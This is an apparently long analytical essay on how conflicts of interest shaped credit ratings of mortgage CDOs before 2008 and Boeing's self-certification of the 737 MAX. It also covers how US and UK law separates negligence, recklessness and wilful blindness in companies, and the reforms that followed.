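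The additions were largest for deals with the smallest AAA portions under the model. In the lowest fifth, the model's figure averaged 43 percent, and the agency approved an average of 69 percent. In the highest fifth, the agency added almost nothing. Good reasons to depart from the model, such as insurance on the deal or an experienced manager, didn't explain the additions. Deals with larger additions also suffered worse downgrades later.

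The agency also departed from its published standard. Until the end of March 2007, only 1.4 percent of the AAA tranches met its stated limit on the chance of default, and most of the rest met only the limit for AA. From about 1 April, most new deals complied exactly, while follow-up reports on older deals kept the old practice. The sudden change suggests someone knew about the gap, although the gap could have begun as a technical mistake that the agency corrected only for new business. Griffin and Tang estimated that without the additions, and under the stated limits, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average.

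*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) tests whether the agencies rated honestly while sellers shopped for the best rating, or whether the agencies "catered", meaning they stretched their standards to win business. It compares how the two largest agencies treated the same deals. Securities with two AAA ratings did worse than those with one, whereas they should have done better if sellers had merely shopped, since they would have passed two honest tests.

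Moody's and S&P also disagreed more than their ratings suggested. For the same CDO, their assumptions about correlation differed by 57 percent on average, and their estimates of default risk by 30 percent. Yet among tranches that both rated and at least one rated AAA, 96 percent by value got AAA from both. When Moody's assumptions allowed a AAA portion 10 percent larger than S&P's did, S&P set its own about 7 percent above what its model allowed. When S&P was more lenient, Moody's went about 3.5 percent above its own model.

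Larger adjustments towards a competitor's estimate predicted more severe downgrades. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that S&P could have made its adjustments honestly, since a competitor might know something useful, but learning from each other should have made the agencies' ratings more accurate. When the agencies later cut these ratings, the one that had originally seen more risk in a deal tended to cut its rating further. The agencies seem to have set aside the risks their own models had estimated, then taken them into account again after the market collapsed.

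Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission about the pressure on rating agencies. He said he had refused only one particularly questionable deal while running one group. The banker took it to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

### How far the ratings fell

Griffin and Tang found that by the end of July 2009, only 36.9 percent of the CDOs' original AAA ratings were intact, and 31.2 percent had fallen to CC, a grade for debt close to default. CDOs built from mortgage securities and similar debts accounted for 42 percent of financial institutions' write-downs worldwide, according to *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010). By October 2008 they had cost Citigroup $34.1 billion and the insurer AIG $33.2 billion.

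The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model on the ground that securities with higher ratings still defaulted less often over ten years, even among mortgage securities and CDOs. This means the ratings contained real information, but ratings can rank securities correctly and still make all of them look too safe. An investor who bought AAA tranches as a substitute for government bonds needed to know how likely a loss was, and knowing that BBB tranches were riskier didn't help much.

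### Models built on good years

The rating agencies defended the failure of their models as an honest error. Deven Sharma, then president of S&P, told Congress in October 2008 that the firm's historical data and assumptions had "significantly underestimated the severity of what has actually occurred".

In the example of ten loans, good data can badly mislead an analyst. In the bottom row of the table, loans default 2.5 percent of the time unless house prices fall. An analyst whose records included no fall would estimate the risk at 2.5 percent and see no correlation between defaults. She could honestly give a AAA rating to 70 percent of the pool, though the right figure was 20 percent. Records covering four seven-year periods would contain no fall about 41 percent of the time, so she needn't have been careless or unusually unlucky.

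Comparing types of CDO supports this explanation. In Griffin and Tang's sample, the agencies had downgraded 78.6 percent of AAA tranches backed mostly by mortgage securities by the end of July 2009, compared with 30 percent of those backed by company loans. Sellers paid for the ratings on both types, so the conflict of interest alone can't explain the gap. These figures somewhat overstate the difference, because the agencies had begun large-scale downgrades of the company-loan tranches only that April.

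Bad data can explain why the models were too generous, but not why an agency approved even larger AAA tranches than its model allowed. The analysts who did so may still have believed in their ratings. One wrote in an email that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it", after complaining that her firm's model missed half the risk. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, searched more than two million emails and found only a few like that. If many analysts had thought they were selling false ratings, more of them would probably have joked or complained about it. Finding so few such emails fits motivated reasoning better than deliberate deception, though careful people may also have kept such thoughts out of their emails.

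### How Boeing approved parts of its own aircraft

For decades, the FAA has used outside engineers to do some of its checking. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which gave manufacturers more power to organise this work. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on how to show that a design meets each requirement. The FAA then decides which findings its own staff will make and which it will delegate. At Boeing, engineers carry out the test or analysis for a delegated finding, and another employee, called an authorized representative, checks the result and approves it on the FAA's behalf. An FAA office oversees the arrangement.

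Regulators delegate mainly because there is so much work. Daniel Elwell, the agency's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that doing it all in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. He was defending his agency after the second crash, but even a much smaller increase would have been hard to get from Congress. Regulators also delegate because the people who best understand a new system usually work for the company that designed it.

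Keeping certification within the government doesn't guarantee a better check. In 2013 regulators grounded another Boeing aircraft, the 787, after two batteries caught fire. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's safety assessment had overlooked the worst effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had missed the omission when it reviewed the assessment.

Boeing hires, pays and promotes its authorized representatives. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who reported to FAA staff even though the company paid them. Under ODA, Boeing chooses the representatives and they report to Boeing managers. The lead administrator of Boeing's ODA unit during the MAX programme was a Boeing vice president.

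Before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, its investigations had found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing the company, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. A settlement that took effect in January 2016 required the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA programme, who remained Boeing employees, to agree that they "will not advocate" for Boeing.

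As the MAX programme went on, the FAA delegated more of the findings to Boeing, including approval of the safety analysis that covered MCAS. Some of the representatives knew about the test pilot's slow response. The House committee found that representatives raised important issues about the MAX within Boeing but failed to adequately inform the FAA.

Indifference does not explain this failure well, since indifferent representatives could have kept quiet at work too. They behaved like conscientious employees who took a concern to their managers and accepted the answer. But the FAA needed them to report an unresolved safety question to it even when their managers considered the matter closed.

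### The 2016 survey

In November 2016, when certification of the MAX was at its busiest, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives about undue pressure. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Among respondents, 39 percent said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

These answers are more valuable than most of the evidence about Boeing's culture because the respondents didn't yet know that the MAX would crash. But the results don't show how often representatives approved something against their judgment. A demand to finish a review by Friday can feel like undue pressure even if the design is sound, and most respondents reported no undue pressure. People who felt strongly may also have been more likely to answer, although those who feared reprisals may not have answered.

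The fear of reporting is probably the more serious result. If nearly a third of representatives are afraid to report pressure, managers and the FAA can't take a lack of complaints as a sign that the system is working. Boeing deserves some credit for running the survey, which a company that wanted to stay ignorant could easily have skipped.

In a survey of FAA safety employees, which the committee cites in a draft dated February 2020, 54 percent of those in the aircraft certification service said that the agency did not delegate work appropriately. These employees answered after the crashes, and some may have wanted the delegated work for themselves, but they were well placed to judge how delegation was working.

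### Customers and employers

A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, but only the FAA could give the MAX its American certificate. Still, Boeing's authorized representatives depended on the company more completely than a rating agency depended on any one bank. A representative who angered her managers might damage her whole career, which was a greater loss than the fee an agency gave up by refusing a deal.

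Large banks could still put a lot of pressure on an agency because there were few of them. Bolton and colleagues report that 12 banks arranged 80 percent of a sample of subprime mortgage securities. An agency that offended one of them risked losing many future deals, so its position was closer to an employee's than the idea of an open market suggests.

Both arrangements also made it easy for each party to rely on someone else's judgment. Investors trusted the ratings, and the agencies trusted what sellers told them about the loans. The FAA relied on Boeing's representatives, and people at Boeing could treat the FAA's acceptance as a sign that the design was safe. Two independent checkers who each miss 10 percent of defects will together miss only 1 percent. If the second trusts the first instead of checking, they will still miss 10 percent, even though both have given their approval.

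A trader who buys a AAA tranche or a manager who reads an approved safety analysis may honestly underestimate the risk because they rely on a judgment that someone else had a financial reason to make. One person then has the incentive and another has the mistaken belief, and both can be sincere in their confidence.

### What an independent certifier would have caught

If certifiers had known exactly as much as they did but hadn't depended on the firms for their pay and careers, they probably wouldn't have made most of the upward adjustments to CDO ratings. Under the agencies' models, the AAA tranches would have been smaller, and an agency with no customers to lose would have had little reason to override the models so often in the same direction. If sellers also couldn't have chosen which ratings to publish, ratings shopping would have stopped.

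Independence would have done much less to correct the assumption that house prices wouldn't fall nationwide. An independent certifier would have had the same records, which showed no nationwide fall. Without a fee at stake, it might have read them more sceptically, as John Paulson did. But Paulson was betting his own fund's money, and most investors with money at stake didn't reach his conclusion. Many AAA tranches would still have failed, though with fewer adjustments there would have been less AAA debt to lose money on.

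It also wouldn't have caught false descriptions of loans unless it knew as much as the sellers, and the agencies knew less. According to *Lemons and CDOs* (2012), securities that went into CDOs later suffered downgrades at least twice as severe as those of comparable securities with the same rating. Whoever chose those securities may have seen differences in quality that the ratings didn't reflect.

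Charging investors wouldn't automatically make a certifier independent either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors have to hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so they can also profit from an inflated rating.

The MAX is the better case for independent certifiers, because Boeing's authorized representatives had information that the FAA lacked. A representative who knew about the test pilot's slow response would have had more reason to report it if the FAA had been their employer. FAA specialists might then have asked for further study, which could have led Boeing to use both sensors before the aircraft entered service.

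But the representatives knew so much partly because they worked at Boeing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insider learns of 90 percent of serious flaws and reports 60 percent of those, so the regulator hears about 54 percent of all serious flaws. An outsider who learns of only 50 percent but reports 95 percent of those would tell the regulator about 48 percent, slightly less than the biased insider. A certifier with the insider's knowledge and the outsider's freedom would report 86 percent, but regulators may not be able to get both in the same person.

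Even a certifier with both might not have acted. The FAA's officials didn't work for Boeing, though the House committee accused the agency of having become too close to the company. They let the MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash, even though they had forecast more crashes.

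## How the law separates negligence from recklessness in a company

The FAA officials who let the 737 MAX keep flying had a forecast that more people would die, while Michael Teal, the programme's chief project engineer, said he hadn't known that MCAS relied on a single sensor. Criminal law treats someone who is aware of a risk more severely than someone who should have been, so courts have had to find ways to distinguish them. Their tests suit a single person much better than a company, whose employees may each know a different part of the danger.

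### Four states of mind

The *Model Penal Code* is a template for criminal statutes, published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Many US states have drawn on it. It sets out four states of mind, and the table shows how each applies to a manager who ships a boiler that explodes.

| State of mind | What the person thinks about the harm | The manager |
|---|---|---|
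| Purposely | Wants it to happen | Hopes the boiler will kill a rival |
| Knowingly | Is aware that it's practically certain | Doesn't want deaths, but knows the boiler will burst |
| Recklessly | Is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and disregards it | Has read a report that the boiler might well burst |
| Negligently | Isn't aware of such a risk, but should be | Never read the report, though any careful manager would have |

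Recklessness and negligence both involve a serious risk and conduct far below the normal standard of care, but only a reckless person is aware of the risk. Under the Code, reckless killing is manslaughter and negligent killing is a less serious crime. If a statute doesn't specify a state of mind for an offence, the Code requires at least recklessness, so someone who never noticed the danger isn't guilty.

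In the earlier model, the informed but indifferent actor was reckless, because it knew that the expected loss was twice its gain. The honest but mistaken actor was negligent at worst, and only if a careful person would have estimated a much higher risk. Many honest errors aren't negligent. For example, the bank analysts who gave a long fall in house prices a 5 percent chance had more than thirty years of national data supporting their estimate.

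The Model Penal Code has no separate level of culpability for motivated reasoning. It considers what people believed, not why, so it treats an engineer whose bonus biased her estimate the same as one misled by thin data. Antill's *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability* compares this scheme with a common view among philosophers that blame depends on how well a person's reasoning responds to reasons. On that view, the first engineer might deserve more blame because her pay influenced an estimate that should have depended only on the evidence.

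### Choosing not to know

The leading American case on wilful blindness concerns a copied deep fryer. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company owned by Global-Tech Appliances, copied a fryer made by the French firm SEB. It bought its sample in Hong Kong, where the fryer carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him it had copied SEB's fryer. He found no patent on the design, and Pentalpha started selling its version.

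SEB sued over Pentalpha's part in its customers' infringement, and had to prove that Pentalpha knew of the patent. In 2011 the Supreme Court decided in *Global-Tech v. SEB* that wilful blindness could count as knowledge. According to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. A lower court had thought it enough that Pentalpha disregarded a known risk. The justices rejected that standard as too loose, but thought Pentalpha's silence towards the lawyer, among other things, met the stricter one. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the test could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

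Most of the strategic ignorance in the earlier sections would not meet this test. The invented firm that refused a free study thought there was a one in five chance that its hazard was real, which is not a high probability. The players who didn't click the button to see how their choice affected a stranger thought harm was as likely as not, and they avoided the information by doing nothing. A firm that leaves a study undone also takes no action, though turning down a specific proposal might count as a deliberate one.

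Recklessness could cover some of these cases, because it requires awareness of a substantial risk but doesn't require the firm to have tried to avoid the facts. A firm would also struggle to justify taking a risk it could have checked for free. But recklessness isn't enough for offences that require knowledge or intent to deceive, which include most frauds.

Under the *Model Penal Code*'s version of the rule, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they "actually believe" that it doesn't exist. This exception protects people who have sincerely talked themselves out of a suspicion.

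In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether companies can defend themselves with excuses they think of afterwards. Two pharmacy chains billing government health programmes at their "usual and customary" prices had reported their full retail prices, although they ran discount schemes. There was evidence that the chains thought the discounted prices were the right ones to report. An appeals court ruled for them anyway, because a reasonable person could have read "usual and customary" to mean the retail prices. The justices unanimously disagreed. They held that liability under the False Claims Act, the law against overcharging the government, depends on what the defendants believed when they submitted their claims. The act also counts deliberate ignorance and recklessness as knowledge.

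A company therefore can't rely on a respectable explanation that nobody had in mind at the time. But focusing on actual belief also helps a defendant who sincerely believed something convenient, and it gives employees a reason not to write down their doubts, since internal messages are usually the best evidence of belief.

### Whose knowledge counts

In US federal law a company is guilty of a crime if any employee commits it while doing their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". It works well when one employee has the whole guilty state of mind, but sometimes several employees may each have only part of it.

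Bownes (1987), in *United States v. Bank of New England*, took the broadest approach to this problem. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than that by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once. The bank reported none of the withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena. The trial judge told the jury to add up what all the employees knew, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and another knew a second part, the bank knew both. The jury convicted the bank but acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers.

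The bank argued on appeal that this punished it for poor internal communication, which is closer to negligence. Judge Hugh Bownes upheld the conviction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge into small pieces and shouldn't escape liability just because no single employee had put them together.

The ruling also required prosecutors to prove that the bank broke the rule wilfully, either through one employee or through "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The jury may not have needed to combine different employees' knowledge. A former teller testified that a head teller had known a withdrawal was reportable and hadn't filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer".

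Other judges have refused to combine employees' knowledge. The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington, considered a case against SAIC, a contractor that advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling slightly radioactive material. SAIC had promised to avoid conflicts of interest but was also working for companies involved in such recycling. The trial judge had told jurors to treat the employees' knowledge as "one collective pool of information". The appeals court rejected this instruction because it would let a plaintiff prove a guilty mind by combining "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" held by people who had never met. It also cited an earlier ruling that a company is liable for its employees' negligence, but that separate negligent acts don't amount to wrongful intent.

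The choice between these approaches would matter a great deal for the 737 MAX. Some Boeing employees knew about the test pilot's slow reaction, and others understood that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Teal said he had known none of this. Boeing's employees collectively knew the main facts by mid-2016, but perhaps no one person knew them all. Adding up their knowledge credits the company with an understanding that no one in it may have had, while looking for one informed person lets a company benefit from keeping its departments from sharing information.

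British courts used to be stricter still, looking for guilt in a company's "directing mind and will", which in practice meant its board and most senior officers, according to Jenner & Block's *Expansion of Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Act 2026*. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The manslaughter case against the ferry company collapsed in 1990 because prosecutors couldn't prove the guilt of anyone senior enough, and the judge wouldn't combine several people's failings. In 2007 Parliament created a separate offence of corporate manslaughter, which depends on how badly senior management organised the work, so prosecutors don't have to prove that one senior person was guilty.

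For other crimes, Parliament has changed whose state of mind counts as the company's. A 2023 act made companies liable for economic crimes by "senior managers", a wider group than the old rule covered. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends this to all crimes, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). The new rule took effect on 29 June 2026 and applies when managers act within their actual or apparent authority, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026). Prosecutors must still prove that at least one senior manager committed the offence, so the change does little to help them when knowledge is spread across several people in a company.

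### Directors who didn't ask

Under company law in Delaware, where Boeing is incorporated, not knowing about a serious risk doesn't always protect directors from liability. Shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. The shareholders must show that the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

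In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let most of the shareholders' claims against Boeing's directors go ahead. According to the D&O Diary (2021), a blog on directors' liability, the shareholders alleged that the board had no means of overseeing aircraft safety before the Lion Air crash and ignored warning signs between that crash and the next. Boeing had given the shareholders its board records. The law firm Weil (2021) noted Zurn's view that if evidence helpful to the directors was missing from those records, it was reasonable to infer that it didn't exist. Directors who had never asked about safety therefore couldn't defend themselves by pointing to the lack of any record that they knew of a problem.

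But the ruling came before any trial, when a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes. The directors then settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, so no court decided whether the claims against them were true. The directors' insurers paid, and the money went to Boeing, since the shareholders had sued on its behalf. The rule also requires very little of a board. A board that sets up a safety committee and listens to its reports will usually avoid liability, even if it learns nothing useful from them.

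### *United States v. Boeing*

In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. It alleged that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS, according to the federal appeals court ruling *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (5th Cir. 2026). The same day, the department filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would drop the charge if Boeing kept to certain terms for three years. Boeing admitted responsibility for the employees' acts. It agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the families of the dead, according to FlightGlobal.

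Boeing was charged with fraud rather than homicide, so at a trial prosecutors would have had to prove that employees meant to deceive the regulator, but not that anyone thought MCAS was dangerous. An employee who considered it harmless could still have lied so that pilots wouldn't be required to train in a simulator. A conviction therefore wouldn't have settled whether Boeing knew the aircraft was dangerous, and no court has decided that question.

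The agreement also stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. This may be true, but both sides had reasons to say so, since the agreement protected Boeing's leaders and gave prosecutors an admission without a trial.

Prosecutors charged only one person over the crashes. Mark Forkner, the pilot who had asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the manual, went on trial in Fort Worth in March 2022 for wire fraud. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. The jury acquitted him in less than two hours.

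Boeing had therefore admitted to a deception, but a jury didn't convict Forkner of taking part in it. The two outcomes don't strictly contradict each other, because Forkner was charged over a scheme to cheat airlines of money, which isn't quite what Boeing had admitted. More importantly, Boeing's admission was one of the conditions for avoiding a trial, while Forkner faced prison and contested every charge.

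In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor, who oversaw both cases, ruled that relatives of people killed in the crashes were victims of Boeing's crime. He found that the conspiracy had "directly and proximately harmed" them, according to the Department of Justice's official case timeline, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. This meant that the deaths were a foreseeable result of misleading the FAA, which could otherwise have required more training. But someone can lie without foreseeing the foreseeable results, and whether a person foresaw the risk is also what separates recklessness from negligence. In 2023 O'Connor wrote that the offence might be "the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history", according to Democracy Now!'s *Jury Awards Family $50M for Daughter's Death in Boeing Crash*. He was describing the crime's consequences, whether or not anyone at Boeing had expected them.

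The department announced in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because of a diversity policy for choosing the monitor who would oversee the company. Fortune (2025) reported that the rejection helped Boeing because it could now dispute whether prosecutors should have charged it as a corporation at all.

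After months of new talks, the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025. Boeing agreed to pay or invest $1.1 billion, made up of a second fine of $243.6 million, another $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for compliance and safety. It would not have to plead guilty or accept an independent monitor. The department then asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge.

O'Connor reluctantly dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. He agreed with the families that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but concluded that he couldn't refuse it just because he disagreed with prosecutors about the public interest. The department had cited the risk of losing at trial, and O'Connor replied that it already had "a confession from Boeing". The confession is a good reason to expect a conviction, but a weaker reason to believe every detail in it, especially since a jury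 had acquitted Forkner.

Thirty-one families asked the Fifth Circuit to revive the criminal case against Boeing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The judges refused on 31 March 2026. They held that prosecutors had consulted the families as the law required, and that the court had no power to review the dismissal itself. They also declined to consider the families' complaints about the secretly negotiated 2021 agreement, because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. The families asked the full court to rehear the case and complained of a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). By late May the court had refused (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors can bring the charge again if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

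The civil trials haven't settled what Boeing knew either, because Boeing has accepted responsibility for the crashes and juries are deciding only how much it should pay. In May 2026 a Chicago jury awarded nearly $50 million to the family of Samya Stumo, who died on the Ethiopian flight at 24. Her mother, Nadia Milleron, told Democracy Now! that the trial "was not about accountability". Another family was preparing for a third damages trial that August, according to *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* (Wood, 2026).

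### Knowledge without fraud in the mortgage cases

In the main fraud case against the mortgage lender Countrywide, appeals judges found no fraud even though they assumed that employees had known about bad loans. In 2007 the company introduced a faster loan approval process, called the High Speed Swim Lane or "the Hustle", which removed several quality checks. It sold many of the loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed mortgage buyers, under contracts that promised loans of investment quality. At trial in 2013, a civil jury found Countrywide and one of its executives liable for fraud. The judge ordered penalties of more than $1.2 billion.

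A federal appeals court in New York reversed the verdict in 2016. The judges accepted for the sake of argument that employees had knowingly sold bad loans. But Countrywide had promised quality in earlier contracts, and the government hadn't proved that anyone intended to break those promises when the company made them. The court held that knowingly breaking a contract and keeping quiet about it is not, in itself, fraud. The reversal is therefore no evidence that the sellers were honest about the loans.

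The government's cases against the two largest rating agencies ended in settlements. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department and a group of states. It didn't admit breaking the law, but it acknowledged in a signed statement of facts that executives had considered the effect on business when deciding whether to update its rating models. S&P had told investors that its ratings were independent of such concerns. Moody's paid almost $864 million in 2017 and acknowledged that it had used a more lenient standard for some of its top ratings than the one it had published.

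These statements are better evidence than the payments, because the agencies' lawyers would have removed any damaging sentence they could. The statements support the research on how agencies adjusted their ratings of mortgage securities. They show that people at the agencies knew business interests were influencing the rating process, but not that those people thought particular ratings were false. An executive who delays a stricter model to keep a client may still think the old model is good enough.

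### What outcomes show about belief

Suppose we think there is a 70 percent chance that a defendant is guilty, and that juries convict 80 percent of guilty defendants and 5 percent of innocent ones. After an acquittal, the chance of guilt falls to about 33 percent. The acquittal is evidence of innocence, but a one in three chance of guilt would still worry an airline or an investor.

A settlement may be almost no evidence of guilt. In a made-up example where 95 percent of guilty companies and 85 percent of innocent ones would settle, a settlement raises the probability of guilt only from 70 to about 72 percent. Large companies have strong reasons to settle whether or not they did anything wrong, because a trial is slow and expensive and a convicted company can lose its government contracts.

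As in the earlier model, holding a company liable for what it knew can also give it a reason not to look for dangers, depending on how the rule is written. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a product has a hidden flaw. A flawed product has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and fixing the flaw would cost $30 million. A free study would show for certain whether the flaw exists. The table compares two rules for what the company must pay after a disaster.

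| What the company pays after a disaster | Expected cost without the study | Expected cost with the study |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million, plus $400 million if it knew of the flaw | $2 million | $3 million |
| $500 million, whatever it knew | $10 million | $3 million |

Under either rule, a company that finds the flaw will fix it, because leaving it would cost an expected $100 million. But under the first rule, the company is better off not looking for it. Wilful blindness wouldn't apply, since it requires a high probability and a 10 percent chance is too low.

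The extra $400 million still gives a company that already knows about the flaw a reason to fix it. Without it, the company would face an expected $20 million in damages, which is less than the cost of the fix. A penalty for knowledge therefore protects people from dangers a company has already found, but can discourage it from looking for others.

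## Reforms that add information and reforms that change incentives

Penalizing a company for knowing about a danger can discourage it from looking for dangers, so lawmakers responding to a disaster have to consider both what decision-makers know and what they stand to lose. In the earlier model, an actor goes ahead when B > s × p̂ × L. Some reforms aim to bring the estimated probability, p̂, closer to the true one. Others raise s, the share of the loss that the decision-maker bears, or protect people whose careers depend on saying yes. The table sorts the main American reforms that followed the 737 MAX crashes and the 2008 crisis, along with one proposal that failed.

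| | Better estimates of risk | Different incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Disclosure of critical systems to the FAA; safety management systems; simulator training | Protection of Boeing's authorized representatives from pressure; FAA control over their appointment; whistleblower rules; executive pay tied to safety |
| Finance | Data on every loan in a pool | Sellers keep 5 percent of the risk; a proposal to assign rating agencies to sellers |

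Making the product itself safer changes p, the true risk, rather than p̂ or s. Taking lead out of gasoline did this, and so did the changes to the MAX. The FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020 with new MCAS software that compared both angle-of-attack sensors, acted only once each time the angle became too high, and could no longer overpower a pilot. Such a fix protects people whether the original cause was error or indifference, so we can't infer from its success which it was.

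### What Congress changed after the MAX crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 contained both kinds of reform. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and explain how that system might fail. The act also required the FAA to make manufacturers run a safety management system (SMS), a set of procedures for collecting reports of hazards, estimating the risks and checking that the fixes work. Boeing already had a voluntary SMS. The FAA issued its rule in 2024 and gave manufacturers until 2027 to comply.

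On the incentive side, the act banned supervisors from interfering with authorized representatives, the Boeing employees who make safety findings for the FAA. It gave the FAA the power to approve each new representative and extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

Congress also ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and held over 250 interviews. Its conclusions appeared in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

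Boeing's written SMS procedures followed international standards, but many employees didn't know what the system was for. They were unsure which reporting channel to use, distrusted the anonymity of one called Speak Up, and preferred to tell their managers about problems. Those reports didn't consistently reach the SMS, so a warning could still go no further than the manager who heard it.

The panel thought Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interfering with its representatives, but managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. Some engineers still answered to their old supervisors despite a new reporting structure. The supervisor who controlled a representative's pay also helped audit her work for the FAA. FAA staff described cases in which their own managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled its representatives and the FAA team overseeing them, without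 consulting either.

Interviews can't show how often retaliation happened. The panel asked Boeing for figures on whether its reforms were working, and Boeing provided none. That could be strategic ignorance, though a company in the middle of a reorganisation might not have measured the results yet.

In 2022, product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of Boeing executives' annual bonus, or roughly $43,000 of a $1 million award. Their long-term awards required them to complete training on the company's safety management system, which rewards attendance more than safety. In 2024 Boeing announced that safety and quality would determine 60 percent of the annual bonus score in its commercial aircraft division. A larger share may not make planes safer, because managers whose bonuses depend on good safety figures may discourage reports that would make those figures worse.

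### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 was climbing through about 14,830 feet when a panel blew out of its side. The panel, a door plug, filled an opening meant for an extra exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries.

According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), Boeing workers had removed four bolts to open the plug at the factory so that others could repair nearby rivets. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have led to an inspection after someone closed the plug. Nobody made the record, so nobody inspected the plug, and the aircraft left the factory without the bolts. The plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch over the aircraft's first flights until it came free.

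When workers opened and closed the plug, nobody on duty had experience with that task. Whoever closed it may not have known that bolts were missing, so honest error is the easiest explanation for what happened on the factory floor.

It's less convincing for managers. Boeing's instructions for removing parts had at least ten years of documented compliance problems. Boeing proposed corrections, the FAA accepted them, and the problems continued. The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) called the problems "repetitive and systemic". Some managers must have known that workers often didn't follow the instructions, though they may not have thought that this could bring down an aircraft. A paperwork problem that recurs for ten years without an accident is a good candidate for normalization of deviance.

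Boeing's voluntary SMS, which it was still developing, didn't identify the risk either. The accident wasn't a fair test of a mandatory SMS, because the FAA hadn't yet introduced one. A statement from the Senate Commerce Committee on the expert panel's findings called for "a real SMS with teeth".

The case does show that independent certification is limited by the records inspectors have. Since 2019, FAA inspectors had signed the final certificate for every new MAX themselves. They had no commercial reason to pass this aircraft, but they lacked any record that someone had opened the plug.

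The FAA's wider investigation bears more directly on the incentive reforms. Between September 2023 and February 2024, it found hundreds of quality violations at the Boeing factory and at the supplier that made the fuselages. It also found that a Boeing employee had pressed an authorized representative to sign off a 737 MAX so the company could keep to its delivery schedule. The representative had already decided the aircraft didn't meet the standards, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026).

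This resembles what happened before the 2020 act. Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020) describes allegations that managers had threatened to replace workers who did inspections for the FAA, and had denied a manager an interview for promotion after he reported undue pressure. So the act didn't end the pressure. Two cases can't show whether it became rarer, since a law that protects people who report pressure should lead to more reports even if there is less pressure.

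The FAA fined Boeing the legal maximum of $3,139,319 for the later violations, and Boeing paid in January 2026. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led a Senate inquiry into the door plug accident, complained that Boeing could absorb such fines as a cost of business. The fine was about what Boeing would have owed Southwest in discounts on three aircraft if the MAX had required simulator training.

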